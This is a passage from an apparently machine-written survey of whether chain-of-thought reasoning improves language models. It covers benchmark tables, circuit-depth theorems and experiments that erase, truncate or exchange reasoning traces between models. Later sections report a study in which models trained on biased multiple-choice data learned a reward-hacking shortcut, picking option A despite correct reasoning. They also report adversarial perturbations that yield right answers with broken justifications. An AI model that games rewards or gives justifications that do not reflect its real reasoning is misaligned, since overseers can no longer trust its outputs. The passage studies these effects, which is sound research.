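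Longer thinking can also increase errors here. The open model gpt-oss-20b gave many more wrong answers on SimpleQA at high effort than at low effort, and 95% of the new errors came from questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one trace, it first guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005" and later wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the year, which was wrong.

### Judgements with a fixed label

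Questions about sentiment, irony and literary structure require interpretation, and a model can seldom answer them by calculation. Researchers can still label each text with a correct answer, which makes these questions formal tasks with a lot of subjective content.

*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested several reasoning prompts on five such classification tasks. The table shows how much a long chain of thought changed the scores of five large models compared with a direct answer. Scores are in macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights rare labels as much as common ones.

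| Change in macro-F1 | News topic | Type of question | Sentiment | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +4.87 | +2.44 | +0.88 | +6.72 | +10.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.15 | +1.49 | +0.57 | +1.94 | +4.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −1.31 | +0.19 | −1.65 | −0.67 |
| Kimi-K2 | +2.13 | −0.53 | −0.80 | +8.45 | +12.52 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.28 | −1.59 | +0.66 | −3.53 | −0.80 |

On topics, question types and sentiment, the changes are mostly small and go in both directions. On sarcasm, the average gain is about 5 points, with gains above 10 for two models and slight losses for two others. Detecting sarcasm doesn't involve equations, so the equals-sign rule does not cover every case. Perhaps a trace lets the model compare a tweet's literal meaning with what its author probably meant, which takes a step or two of reasoning.

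The small models' results warrant more caution. With direct answers, Gemma-3-4B labelled only 29% of the sarcasm tweets correctly and Qwen3-8B 32%, while random guessing between the two labels would get about 50%. An ordinary step-by-step prompt raised these figures to 50% and 59%, but almost any change might have helped models that were doing so badly. Llama-3.1-8B had a better direct score, and the same prompt lowered its macro-F1 on sarcasm from 62 to 52.

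The effect of thinking is even less consistent in literary analysis. For *LitVISTA* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked the events in chapters of fiction by their role, such as moving the plot forward or suspending it, and linked each event to the one it depends on. Models then had to reproduce the roles and links. With thinking, the combined score rose from 0.13 to 0.31 for GPT-5, from 0.08 to 0.36 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.31 to 0.38 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 0.37 to 0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.35 to 0.19 for Doubao-seed-1.6. Lu and colleagues also list a fall for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Ku notes that thinking can't be turned off in this model, so it is unclear what the two versions were.

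GPT-5's gain came entirely from the links, where its score rose from 0.07 to 0.65, while its score on the roles fell from 0.43 to 0.20. Linking events across a chapter takes more bookkeeping than judging what each event does for the story, so this fits the idea that a trace mainly stores intermediate results. Opus 4.5's result does not fit this idea, since its link score dropped from 0.51 to 0.16. The reference labels for the roles are also uncertain, because the annotators' agreement on them was only 0.49 before they settled their differences. Lu and colleagues regard such analysis as a diagnostic for storytelling, but a model could misjudge a chapter's structure and still write a good chapter.

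Thinking might help a model decide whether to refuse a request, because the model could recognise a harmful request in disguise or notice that an alarming question is innocent. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, testing four open reasoning models on about 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,900 harmless ones. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and recorded whether the majority refused or complied.

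Thinking left the majority decision unchanged for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Where decisions did change, three models became more compliant, which improved their results on harmless prompts and worsened them on harmful ones. GPT-OSS-20B became less compliant, so it did better on harmful prompts and worse on harmless ones.

Ri and colleagues also found that the models had largely decided early in the trace whether to refuse. A simple classifier could usually predict the final decision from the network's internal state at the first token of the trace. When the researchers kept only the first fifth of a trace and sampled several responses from that point, the responses nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. So a long trace that appears to weigh a request often has little influence on the decision. A summary score for either set of prompts alone would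 have hidden the trade-off and made thinking look clearly helpful or clearly harmful.

### Unstable baselines and mismatched models

Outside mathematics, many gains from thinking are two or three points, and rewording the direct prompt can shift a score by that much. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to state the final answer immediately and then justify it. The justification comes too late to influence the answer, so any improvement must come from the instruction. Accuracy still rose in 84.62% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. Most changes on general benchmarks were small, but Llama-3.1-8B went from 27.47% to 37.17% on MMLU-Pro.

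This matters most for claim A when comparing a gain of one or two points on general questions with a gain of nearly zero. It hardly matters for school mathematics under a strict direct-answer rule. Under that rule, Llama-3.3-70B, a capable model, got 34.27% of GSM8K right, and the new instruction raised its score to 35.78%. A gain of dozens of points from written steps is far larger than that increase.

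Some frequently quoted gaps compare different models, so they don't isolate the effect of reasoning. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) contains 23 difficult tasks covering logic, arithmetic, causal judgement, humour and more. The best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. That 35-point gap reflects every difference between the two models, including their training data and perhaps their size, as well as the reasoning trace. The averages are also harmonic means, which fall sharply if a model fails even one task. A model with 50% on one task and 2% on another has an ordinary average of 26% but a harmonic mean of about 4%. A reasoning model that merely avoids complete failures will therefore score much higher.

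A trace also does not guarantee good reasoning. Ku tested two small models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to write traces in the same format. They scored 56% and 53% on the newer LSAT, where R1 itself scored 98.7%. In a pilot, Ku had the 7B model write five traces per question and trained a second copy of it to pick the most rigorous one. This raised accuracy from 51.9% for the first trace to 63.6%. A majority vote among the five answers reached 55.8%. The pilot had 77 questions, so the improvement over the first trace was nine more correct answers.

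## Why a short checkable answer depends on the reasoning before it

Reasoning traces tend to help most when each step needs the result of an earlier one, as in mathematics or in questions that combine several facts. This may be because the network's design limits how many such steps a model can carry out in one forward pass, and writing tokens lets it get around that limit.

### Why writing adds steps

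Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer computes a set of numbers for every token in the text, using what the layer below computed for that token and the tokens before it. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps a single pass can perform in sequence, with each step using the result of the last. A longer prompt gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel but does not raise that limit.

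Each token the model writes becomes input to the bottom layer on the next pass, so a result that took every layer to compute is available from the start of that pass. A 40-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens runs through its layers 1,000 times, so a late token can depend on up to 40,000 layer computations in sequence.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by treating a forward pass as a circuit, a network of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from its input to its output. A family of circuits is shallow if its depth stays the same however long the input gets, while the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. Computer scientists call this class TC⁰. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer's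 forward pass belongs to TC⁰ if the network stores its numbers with limited precision. Any procedure that runs the model a fixed number of times also belongs to TC⁰.

Shallow circuits can still sort a list and multiply or divide long numbers, but they have trouble when the order of many steps matters.

### Five cups and a minute hand

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. "Left" moves the third cup to the front, and "right" moves the last cup to third place. The task is to give the final row after left, right, left, right.

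| Move | Row after the move |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| left | C A B D E |
| right | C A E B D |
| left | E C A B D |
| right | E C D A B |

The right-hand column is a trace. Each row follows easily from the row above and the next move, and the last row is the answer. The answer depends on the order of the moves as well as the number of each kind, since two left moves followed by two right moves would give B C D E A instead.

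Mathematicians call such a rearrangement a permutation. Multiplying permutations means carrying them out one after another. If the list is $g_1, g_2, \ldots, g_n$, each row is a running product $P_t = P_{t-1}\,g_t$, and the answer is $P_n$. Left and right moves can produce 60 different rows. The corresponding 60 permutations form a group called $A_5$, and in He and colleagues' version of the task, each item on the list can be any of these permutations.

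The minute hand of a clock also has 60 positions, but its final position is much easier to compute from a list of moves. Moving it forward by 12, 35 and 50 minutes has the same result in any order, so a circuit can add all the numbers at once and take the remainder after dividing by 60. Nobody knows a shallow circuit that can compute the final arrangement of the cups from a list of moves, and most of He and colleagues' results on the cups assume that none exists.

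They call the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on a task the task's ceiling:

$$\text{ceiling}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C}\ \Pr\big[\,C(x) = y(x)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a random input of length $n$, $y(x)$ is its correct answer, and $C$ ranges over circuits with depth at most $d$ and at most $n^s$ gates. The ceiling gives three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if no shallow circuit solves every input. One may still solve almost all of them. This happens with the cups if nearly every list contains at most three real moves and otherwise leaves the row alone, because a circuit can pick out the three and combine them.
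- A task is average-case serial if its ceiling stays below 1 by a fixed margin on long inputs. If the list can also include swaps of two cups, 120 rows are possible. A shallow circuit can work out which half contains the answer by counting the permutations that amount to an odd number of swaps, but it then has to guess among 60.
- A task is maximally serial if its ceiling is no better than guessing. The cups with random permutations from $A_5$ are such a task, with a ceiling of 1/60.

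The minute hand's ceiling is 1, so that task is not serial at all.

### Necessity, Depth and Locality

He and colleagues prove three theorems about any transformer, however its developers trained it. Write $\text{acc}$ for the model's accuracy with its own trace.

Necessity concerns a trace that someone erases and replaces with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or copies of the question. The passes that wrote the original trace then no longer affect the answer, which comes from the question through a fixed number of passes. Therefore

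$$\text{acc}_{\text{erased}} \le \text{ceiling}, \qquad \text{acc} - \text{acc}_{\text{erased}} \ge \text{acc} - \text{ceiling}.$$

If a model scores 90% on a task when it reasons first, but can score at most 30% without reasoning, then removing the reasoning must lower its score by at least 60 points. Replacing the reasoning with filler tokens doesn't prevent this, because filler allows more computation in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps.

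Depth concerns imitations. Suppose a shallow circuit writes traces that resemble the model's own, and let $\eta$ be the average distance between the two, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap. Then

$$\text{acc} - \text{ceiling} \le \eta.$$

In the example, the distance must be at least 0.6. A successful trace on a serial task must therefore contain steps that build on one another, and the number of these steps must grow with the input. No training method can compress that reasoning into a fixed number of tokens without losing accuracy.

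Locality concerns the moment when the trace is complete. Let $\text{dec}$ be the best accuracy of any shallow circuit that receives the question and the finished trace. The model itself produces a short answer in one more pass, so it is such a circuit, and

$$\text{acc} \le \text{dec}.$$

With the cups, that circuit only has to copy the last row.

Locality is the strongest theoretical argument for claim B. If the answer is short and the answerer can't continue reasoning, every long sequence of dependent steps has to be in the trace already. The argument doesn't depend on who wrote the trace, so it also applies when one model answers from another's reasoning. A stronger answerer can still read the trace more reliably, or solve more questions in a single pass without it. But it can't replace a long series of missing steps. (A long answer takes many passes and can do sequential work of its own.)

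The theorem guarantees that some shallow circuit can read the answer from the trace, but a particular answerer may fail to. He et al. construct two networks that write identical traces for the cup task and always answer correctly. When the trace's tokens are shuffled, one network still answers every question correctly, while the other's accuracy falls almost to chance. These networks are artificial, and two networks that He et al. trained on the same teacher's traces responded alike to shuffling. The construction still shows that the answerer effect can be nonzero even when a shallow circuit can read the answer from the trace.

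### Small networks trained on the cups

He et al. trained small transformers from scratch to multiply lists of up to 128 permutations from $A_5$. Networks that wrote every running product answered all the lists correctly. When the researchers replaced the running products with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, about the 1.67% expected from guessing.

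Other networks had to answer without writing a trace, although they were given the correct running product at every position during training. They could follow about 8 permutations with two layers, 30 with four, and 110 with eight. An eight-layer network that follows 110 permutations must combine many of them in each layer. A circuit can do this by multiplying neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on. This takes seven rounds for a list of 128, and the depth required grows slowly as the list gets longer.

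The researchers also trained four-layer networks to write only some of the running products. Even networks that wrote every second product did no better than guessing. A four-layer network can combine about 30 permutations in one pass when it is trained on every intermediate result, so limited depth can't explain this failure. The networks probably failed to learn to combine two permutations per step when the training targets left out the result in between. If so, written steps help partly because they make a task easier to learn.

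### Erasing, cutting and shuffling real traces

He and colleagues tested four models that people use: Qwen3-32B and three models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. All four answered problems from MATH-500, and Qwen3-32B also answered problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each model first wrote its reasoning trace. The researchers then edited the trace, closed the reasoning block and made the model state its final answer immediately.

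Replacing the reasoning trace with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. These losses are far larger than the roughly 10 points that Zhang and colleagues' small R1 models gained from thinking on MATH-500, probably because the R1 models could still work through the problem in the visible answer when they skipped thinking.

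Without the trace, the models still solved 13 to 33% of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most. Erasing the trace lowered accuracy by about the same amount at every size. Larger models could therefore answer more problems in a single pass, but they relied on the trace for about the same share of problems.

Cutting a reasoning trace short shows at what point in the trace the model can give the answer. The table gives Qwen3-32B's results on AIME 2024 with only the first part of each trace.

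| Part of the trace kept | Correct answers | Problems whose answer already appears in that part |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| First 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| First 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

Accuracy stays just below the share of problems whose answer has already appeared in the trace, so the model could apparently finish very few problems once the trace stopped. The figures in the last column may be slightly too high, because a number can appear in a trace by coincidence before the model has derived it.

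Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning trace changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. A sentence that states the result stays intact, so the model only has to find it. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the trace, leaving Qwen3-32B with 0% on AIME and 33% on MATH-500. The correct answer was still among the shuffled tokens in 33 to 45% of cases, but nothing marked it as the answer.

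Claim B predicts these results, but they also reveal a problem with testing it, because answer leakage makes almost any answerer look unimportant.

The same pattern appeared in Qwen3 models after further reinforcement learning, even when the reward was random. Shuffling the sentences had a larger effect on one of these, an 8B model, lowering its accuracy from 78% to 69%.

### How far the theorems reach

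The theorems are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as inputs become arbitrarily long. At any single length, a large enough circuit could store every answer in a table. A network with dozens of layers might also be able to multiply quite long lists of permutations in pairs. The theorems therefore can't rule out some model solving a given benchmark in one pass.

Nobody knows the ceiling of MATH-500 or AIME, and erasing a model's traces doesn't reveal it. He and colleagues found this limitation when they tested Qwen3 models on several tasks put into words, with traces of up to 2,048 tokens. They described permutations from $A_5$ as rotations of an object. With four rotations, Qwen3-32B scored 62% with its trace and 1% with filler in its place. They expected filler to do little harm on a task equivalent to the minute hand, which has a ceiling of 1, but the model's score fell from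 60% to 1%. When the task was to count marked items, filler lowered the score by 2 points on the shortest input and 80 on the longest, although a shallow circuit can count. The models had evidently learned to work step by step even where a shortcut exists.

The drops of 52 to 82 points therefore show how heavily these models rely on their reasoning traces, but may overstate how much the problems require a trace. A reasoning block full of filler may also confuse the models and cause part of the drop, because it is unlike anything they see in ordinary use.

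The ceiling for the cups also depends on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class that contains it and whose circuits may become slowly deeper as the input grows. The assumption was still open in September 2026, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of AI-written results as of October 7, lists no proof of it among its 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. He and colleagues don't need the assumption for networks that store every number with a fixed number of bits, where they can use the simpler task of deciding whether a list contains an odd number of ones.

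### Fifty steps in a row

Claim B concerns the quality of the trace, which matters so much on formal tasks because errors accumulate.

Suppose a problem takes 50 dependent steps, each step is right with probability 0.99 regardless of the others, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. The probability of a correct answer is then $0.99^{50}$, or 61%. If each step is right with probability 0.999, it rises to 95%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point per step raises the probability of a correct answer by more than 30 points.

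| Dependent steps | All right at 0.99 per step | All right at 0.999 per step | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 4 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% | 35 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 60.6% | 60 |

The same arithmetic shows why the thinker can matter more than the answerer. Suppose the weak model performs any step correctly with probability 0.99 and the strong model with probability 0.999, and reading the answer from the trace counts as one more step. On a 50-step problem, replacing the weak thinker with the strong one raises the score by about 34 points, while replacing the weak answerer raises it by less than one, because the thinker performs 50 steps and the answerer performs one. This advantage mostly disappears on a question that takes one or two steps.

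In practice, steps depend on one another, and some are much harder than others. With a constant error rate, doubling the number of steps would square the accuracy. Qwen3-32B scored 62% on four rotations, so it would score 38% on eight and 15% on sixteen, but it actually scored 29% and 4%. The 2,048-token limit may explain some of the extra decline by cutting off the longer traces.

Real models can also detect and correct their mistakes. Suppose the model checks every step, catches 90% of its errors and redoes those steps with the same 1% chance of error. The error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.11%, and the probability of finishing all 50 steps correctly rises from 61% to 95%. If the model catches only half of its errors, that probability rises to 78%.

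The check must also leave correct steps unchanged. If it catches 90% of errors but replaces 1% of correct steps with wrong ones, the probability of success drops to 58%, which is worse than not checking. A model that keeps writing "wait" and reopening questions it has already settled may have this problem.

A single check at the end can be enough, for example putting a solution back into the original equation. If this check catches 90% of wrong results and never rejects a right one, and the model gets one fresh attempt after a rejection, the success rate on the 50-step problem rises from 61% to 82%. Self-correction means that a single mistake does less harm, but also that the difference between good and bad reasoners depends partly on how well they judge a step.

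### Reasoning as repeated choice

In *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) explain the benefit of written steps by treating answering as a choice among $N$ possible answers, and reasoning as a series of smaller choices among plausible next steps. If step $k$ offers $m_k$ options, and every path leads to a different answer, the product of the $m_k$ is $N$.

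A choice is harder to learn when it has more options, because each option has fewer training examples and lies closer to its neighbours. Nadgir and colleagues estimate that the error grows as $m^{2/d}D^{-1/d}$, where $D$ is the number of training examples and $d$ the number of dimensions needed to describe the input. With a constant $c$, the two ways of answering compare as follows:

$$E_{\text{direct}} = c\,D^{-1/d}\,N^{2/d}, \qquad E_{\text{reason}} \le c\,D^{-1/d}\sum_{k} m_k^{2/d}$$

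The error of a direct answer depends on the product of the numbers of options at each step, while the error of step-by-step reasoning depends only on their sum. If $d = 2$, the error is proportional to the number of options, so answering a question with 64 possible answers directly gives an error of 64 units. Splitting the question into two steps with eight options each gives an error of 8 + 8 = 16 units, and three steps with four options each give 12. An uneven split, into one step with 32 options and one with two, gives 34.

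The chance that at least one step is wrong is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, even when the steps are not independent. For fifty steps with a 1% error rate each, that upper limit is 50%, compared with an actual chance of 39.5% if the steps are independent.

Extra steps help only up to a point, after which each one adds more error than it removes. The best number of options per step is $e^{d/2}$, about 2.7 in this example, which implies about four steps for 64 answers. Answering a yes/no question in two steps, with several routes to the same answer, raises the error from 2 units to about 2.8. This fits the small or negative gains from reasoning on some simple questions. In this account, the best length also increases with the size of the task, which is consistent with He and colleagues' result that the trace must grow with the input on serial tasks.

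The evidence for this account is mixed. When Nadgir and colleagues trained an image classifier to sort pictures into a growing number of meaningful groups, its error rose roughly as predicted, and the error hardly changed when the groups were random. They also used different prompts to make language models reason at different lengths. Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and MATH-500 and DeepSeek-V3 on AIME made the fewest errors at intermediate lengths, though the hardest AIME problems had no clear best length. Nadgir and colleagues don't regard this as definitive proof. Their derivation gives only upper limits on error, and they treat the limit for direct answers as the actual error, so splitting a question may help less than the derivation suggests.

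They also measured how uncertain Qwen3-32B was about each next token. In worked solutions to GSM8K problems, its uncertainty was about a tenth of that in ordinary encyclopedia text. When it had to give the GSM8K answer immediately, it was about as uncertain as in the encyclopedia text. Each step of a written solution is thus easier for the model than answering the whole question at once.

Nadgir and colleagues warn that their analysis may not cover creative writing. It assumes that the model can tell which next steps are plausible and errs only in choosing among them. With a story, the acceptable answers may be as varied as the possible prompts, and the tree of choices is unclear, "if it even exists". The 50-step calculation also assumes that each step is either right or wrong, but a writer who sends a character to Lisbon instead of Oslo may get an equally good story. An open-ended task can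 still contain steps that must be right, such as the order of events in a mystery, and errors in those could accumulate in the same way.

### Right answers with broken reasoning, and the reverse

*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) seems to show that a model can easily give a right answer after nonsensical reasoning, which would be evidence against the claim that short answers depend on the reasoning before them. Jiang, Xu and colleagues searched for small changes to questions, such as inserted stray tokens, that spoiled a model's reasoning but not its answer. In one question, a child has 9 balloons and two others have 5 and 2. After the change, DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model still gave the correct total of 16, but its explanation counted one group of balloons twice and arrived at 18.

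However, the models gave their answers first, so the reasoning couldn't influence the answers. Jiang, Xu and colleagues chose this order so that they could disturb the explanation without changing the answer. Their experiment shows that models can produce unreliable justifications, but it doesn't test whether reasoning helps when it comes first.

Their accuracy figures, from before any changes to the questions, are more informative here.

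| Accuracy with the answer first | SingleEq (one step) | GSM8K (several steps) | StrategyQA (commonsense, yes/no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.5% | 16.1% | 68.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.6% | 11.4% | 64.0% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 70.9% | 9.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0% | 24.8% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 84.1% | 22.5% | 56.2% |

All five models solved most one-step problems without a trace and failed most of the problems with several steps. Both sets consist of school mathematics with short numerical answers, so the most obvious difference between them is the number of steps. The attack began only after a model had answered the original question correctly, which on GSM8K limited it to the 10 to 25% of problems that the model could solve without a trace. Even on those problems, the changes left a right answer with wrong reasoning in at most 18.5% of cases. The study's "right answers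 with broken reasoning" therefore come from questions for which the model being tested did not need a trace.

The opposite mismatch, a wrong answer after correct reasoning, is a more serious objection to claim B. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) deliberately produced this mismatch in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on them with reinforcement learning. In one version of the training data, option A was always correct. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct option in random positions.

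In one test question, a model with 3 billion parameters had to find how much more juice box C costs than juice box B. It correctly worked out prices of $11 and $9 and a difference of $2, which was option D, but then chose option A, which was 3.

A judge model estimated how often this happened, by checking whether the reasoning supported the right answer when the chosen option was wrong.

| Right reasoning, wrong option | Trained with shuffled options | Trained with A always correct |
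|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 29% |

A stricter test, which compared only the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, gave lower rates, such as 19% for the 3B model and 29% for the 1.5B model. The true frequency is therefore uncertain, but it rose sharply in several models under both methods.

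The test questions did need some reasoning, but the biased training questions did not, because a model could earn full reward by always choosing A. Training also began with single-letter answers, then had the models answer before reasoning, and put the reasoning first only in the last stage. The models could therefore have learned to choose A before they were trained to reason first. Once their answers no longer depended on their reasoning, even a good trace could not help, and accuracy on the shuffled test fell towards the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right.

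The step from trace to answer limited these models, even on a formal task with a short answer. Their training was deliberately extreme, and the problem was learned behavior more than a lack of capacity. After 200 further training steps with shuffled options, the judge found the mismatch in under 1% of the 3B model's answers, but still in 25% of the 1.5B model's. Claim B therefore requires an answerer that uses the trace, which ordinary training usually encourages but does not guarantee.

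## Giving one model's reasoning to another on checkable tasks

If claim B is right, a small answerer should score almost as well as a large one on a formal task once both have read the same good reasoning trace. Researchers have tested this by having models exchange traces.

### Five thinkers and five answerers

Khalafyan used five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, both to write reasoning traces and to answer from them. The test was GPQA, which has 448 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Each model wrote one trace per question, of up to 32,768 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. All five models then received that trace, followed by the question and an instruction to write only the letter of the correct option.

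| Accuracy (%) | 0.6B answerer | 1.7B answerer | 4B answerer | 8B answerer | 14B answerer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B thinker | 14.1 | 16.5 | 19.6 | 19.9 | 20.5 | 18.1 |
| 1.7B thinker | 22.1 | 27.2 | 29.5 | 32.4 | 33.7 | 29.0 |
| 4B thinker | 34.2 | 34.6 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 42.0 | 38.5 |
| 8B thinker | 42.2 | 43.1 | 44.0 | 46.7 | 51.8 | 45.5 |
| 14B thinker | 54.2 | 54.7 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 59.2 | 56.5 |
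| Mean | 33.3 | 35.2 | 37.9 | 39.7 | 41.4 | |

Going from the smallest thinker to the largest raises the mean by 38 points, from 18.1% to 56.5%. Going from the smallest answerer to the largest raises it by 8 points, from 33.3% to 41.4%. The thinker therefore has the larger effect, as claim B predicts. It also has the larger effect at every step up in size, adding 7 to 11 points while the answerer adds 2 or 3.

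For any two models, the two mixed pairs are enough to show which effect is larger:

$$\text{average thinker effect} - \text{average answerer effect} = S(t_{\text{strong}}, a_{\text{weak}}) - S(t_{\text{weak}}, a_{\text{strong}})$$

In this grid, the 14B thinker with the 0.6B answerer scores 54.2% and the reverse pair scores 20.5%, so the score is almost 34 points higher when the larger model is the thinker. The scores of the two models working alone cancel out in this comparison.

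The results of this experiment need to be interpreted cautiously. The lowest score with the smallest thinker, 14.1%, is about five standard errors below the 25% expected from guessing a letter every time, so ignorance can't explain it. More likely, many replies contained no usable letter, or the long traces caused trouble. The smallest thinker wrote the longest traces, and a model that always picks the most probable token can get stuck repeating itself. The software also truncated inputs of more than 32,768 tokens, so a trace that used its whole token allowance left no room for the question after it.

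Claim B doesn't depend on the 0.6B model, however. With that model excluded from both roles, replacing a 1.7B thinker with a 14B one still adds 26 points, and the same change to the answerer adds 7.

Khalafyan gives the uncertainty of each score as about 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points, which is less than the 0.22 points a single question is worth. The standard error for a score near 50% on 448 questions is 2.4 points. Comparisons between answerers are somewhat more precise because they all read the same traces, but a two-point difference between neighbouring sizes could still be chance. Khalafyan also writes that a larger answerer adds between 4 and 21 points, depending on the thinker, but the range in the table is 4.9 to 11.6.

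The more serious limitation is that the answerer only had to write one letter, which the trace may already have named. The thinker effect is nearly the same for all five answerers, between 36 and 40 points, as it would be if they all copied the trace's conclusion.

### When the answer appears in the trace

Cheng and colleagues directly tested for copying. Their three providers were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters each. Working alone, the providers scored 70 to 84% on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, while the four receivers, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, scored 16 to 46%.

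The other two tests were MMLU-Pro, with ten options per question, and ZebraLogic. A ZebraLogic puzzle gives clues about the residents of a row of houses. The model must work out who lives where and what each person owns or does, and its solution counts only if every detail is right.

Receivers given the complete trace scored almost as well as the model that wrote it. The average gap was 0.17 points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, where some receivers also got the required format wrong. Receivers whose AIME scores differed by 30 points when working alone therefore scored nearly the same with the trace.

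To find out when a trace becomes sufficient, Cheng and colleagues divided each one into ten parts of similar length. They gave the receivers the first part, then the first two, and so on. At each point they tested the receivers with the reasoning block closed, which forced an answer, and with it open. They took the majority answer from five attempts in each case.

They also recorded when the trace first stated the correct answer. For AIME, they used software to search for the number. For the other two tests, they used a judge model to find where the trace explicitly stated the full answer, and they found no errors when they checked 50 cases per test by hand. The table covers cases in which the provider was right and the receiver was right at least once.

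| First correct answer came before the trace stated it | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver forced to answer | 5.5% | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| Receiver free to continue reasoning | 88.1% | – | 77.1% |

On AIME, 94.5% of the first correct forced answers came at or after the point where the answer leaked. This figure may be slightly too high because the right number can appear by chance.

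All four receivers improved at almost the same rate as the trace grew longer, so their own abilities hardly mattered.

The result was different on MMLU-Pro, where the receivers already performed differently without a trace and kept roughly the same ranking until the trace was nearly complete. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the receivers' own knowledge and their skill at choosing between options. Because these differences made it hard to tell what the trace had contributed, they give no figure for continued reasoning on this test. Luck probably accounts for part of the 64.4%, since each longer portion of the trace gives the receiver another chance to guess correctly among ten options. A lucky guess is much less likely on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

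On ZebraLogic, the receivers gave the full solution before the trace did in 40.1% of cases, but this figure overstates their independence. By the first correct forced answer, the trace had already stated 82.8% of the solution's details on average, so a receiver could copy those and fill in the rest. When receivers were free to continue reasoning, they needed only 37.7% of the details.

Cheng and colleagues also asked whether agreement among receivers could show that a trace was long enough. On AIME, they stopped the trace once all four receivers had given the same forced answer for two consecutive portions. This used 82% of the provider's tokens and scored 1.5 points above the provider alone. In 92% of these cases the answer already appeared in the trace, so agreement was mostly a sign of leakage.

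### What copying means for claim B

A simple model shows how copying produces a large thinker effect. Suppose thinker $t$ ends its trace with the right answer on a share $p_t$ of the problems. Answerer $a$ copies the stated answer with probability $c_a$, and otherwise solves the problem alone with accuracy $g_a$. Then

$$S(t,a) = c_a\,p_t + (1 - c_a)\,g_a$$

In a hypothetical example, one thinker is right 40% of the time and another 80%. The weak answerer copies the thinker's answer 95% of the time and would solve 10% of the problems alone, while the strong answerer copies 99% of the time and would solve 30%. With the weak thinker, the weak answerer scores 38.5% and the strong one 39.9%. With the strong thinker, they score 76.5% and 79.5%. Switching to the strong thinker therefore raises the score by an average of 39 points, while switching to the strong answerer raises it by only 2, even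 though the strong answerer would solve three times as many problems alone.

In such a case claim B is true but uninformative, because the thinker has solved the problem and the answerer reports the solution. An experiment that gives the answerer complete traces can't separate the value of the reasoning from the value of the final result. The quality measure from Li and colleagues has the same weakness, because a one-line trace that states the right answer would get a top score.

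This doesn't make the thinker effect an experimental error. By the Locality theorem of He and colleagues, a finished trace must already contain nearly everything a short answer needs, so a trace that works on a long problem will usually state or almost state its answer. The same happens when one model does both the reasoning and the answering. Claim B is therefore correct about ordinary use, where a better thinker solves more problems and a better answerer can add little to a finished solution. These experiments don't show whether good reasoning helps an answerer that doesn't yet have the result.

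Cutting every trace at the same point, such as after the first 20%, doesn't guarantee that the answer is removed. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often the right answer appeared in the first fifth of a trace on MATH-500. The share was about 36% for two models trained on ordinary traces and 45 to 49% for models trained on traces whose writer had seen the answer beforehand. Some of these appearances must be coincidences, since many MATH-500 answers are small numbers.

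### When all the thinkers are right

Another way to separate reasoning from results is to use only problems that every thinker solved, so thinkers can't differ in how often their traces reach the right answer.

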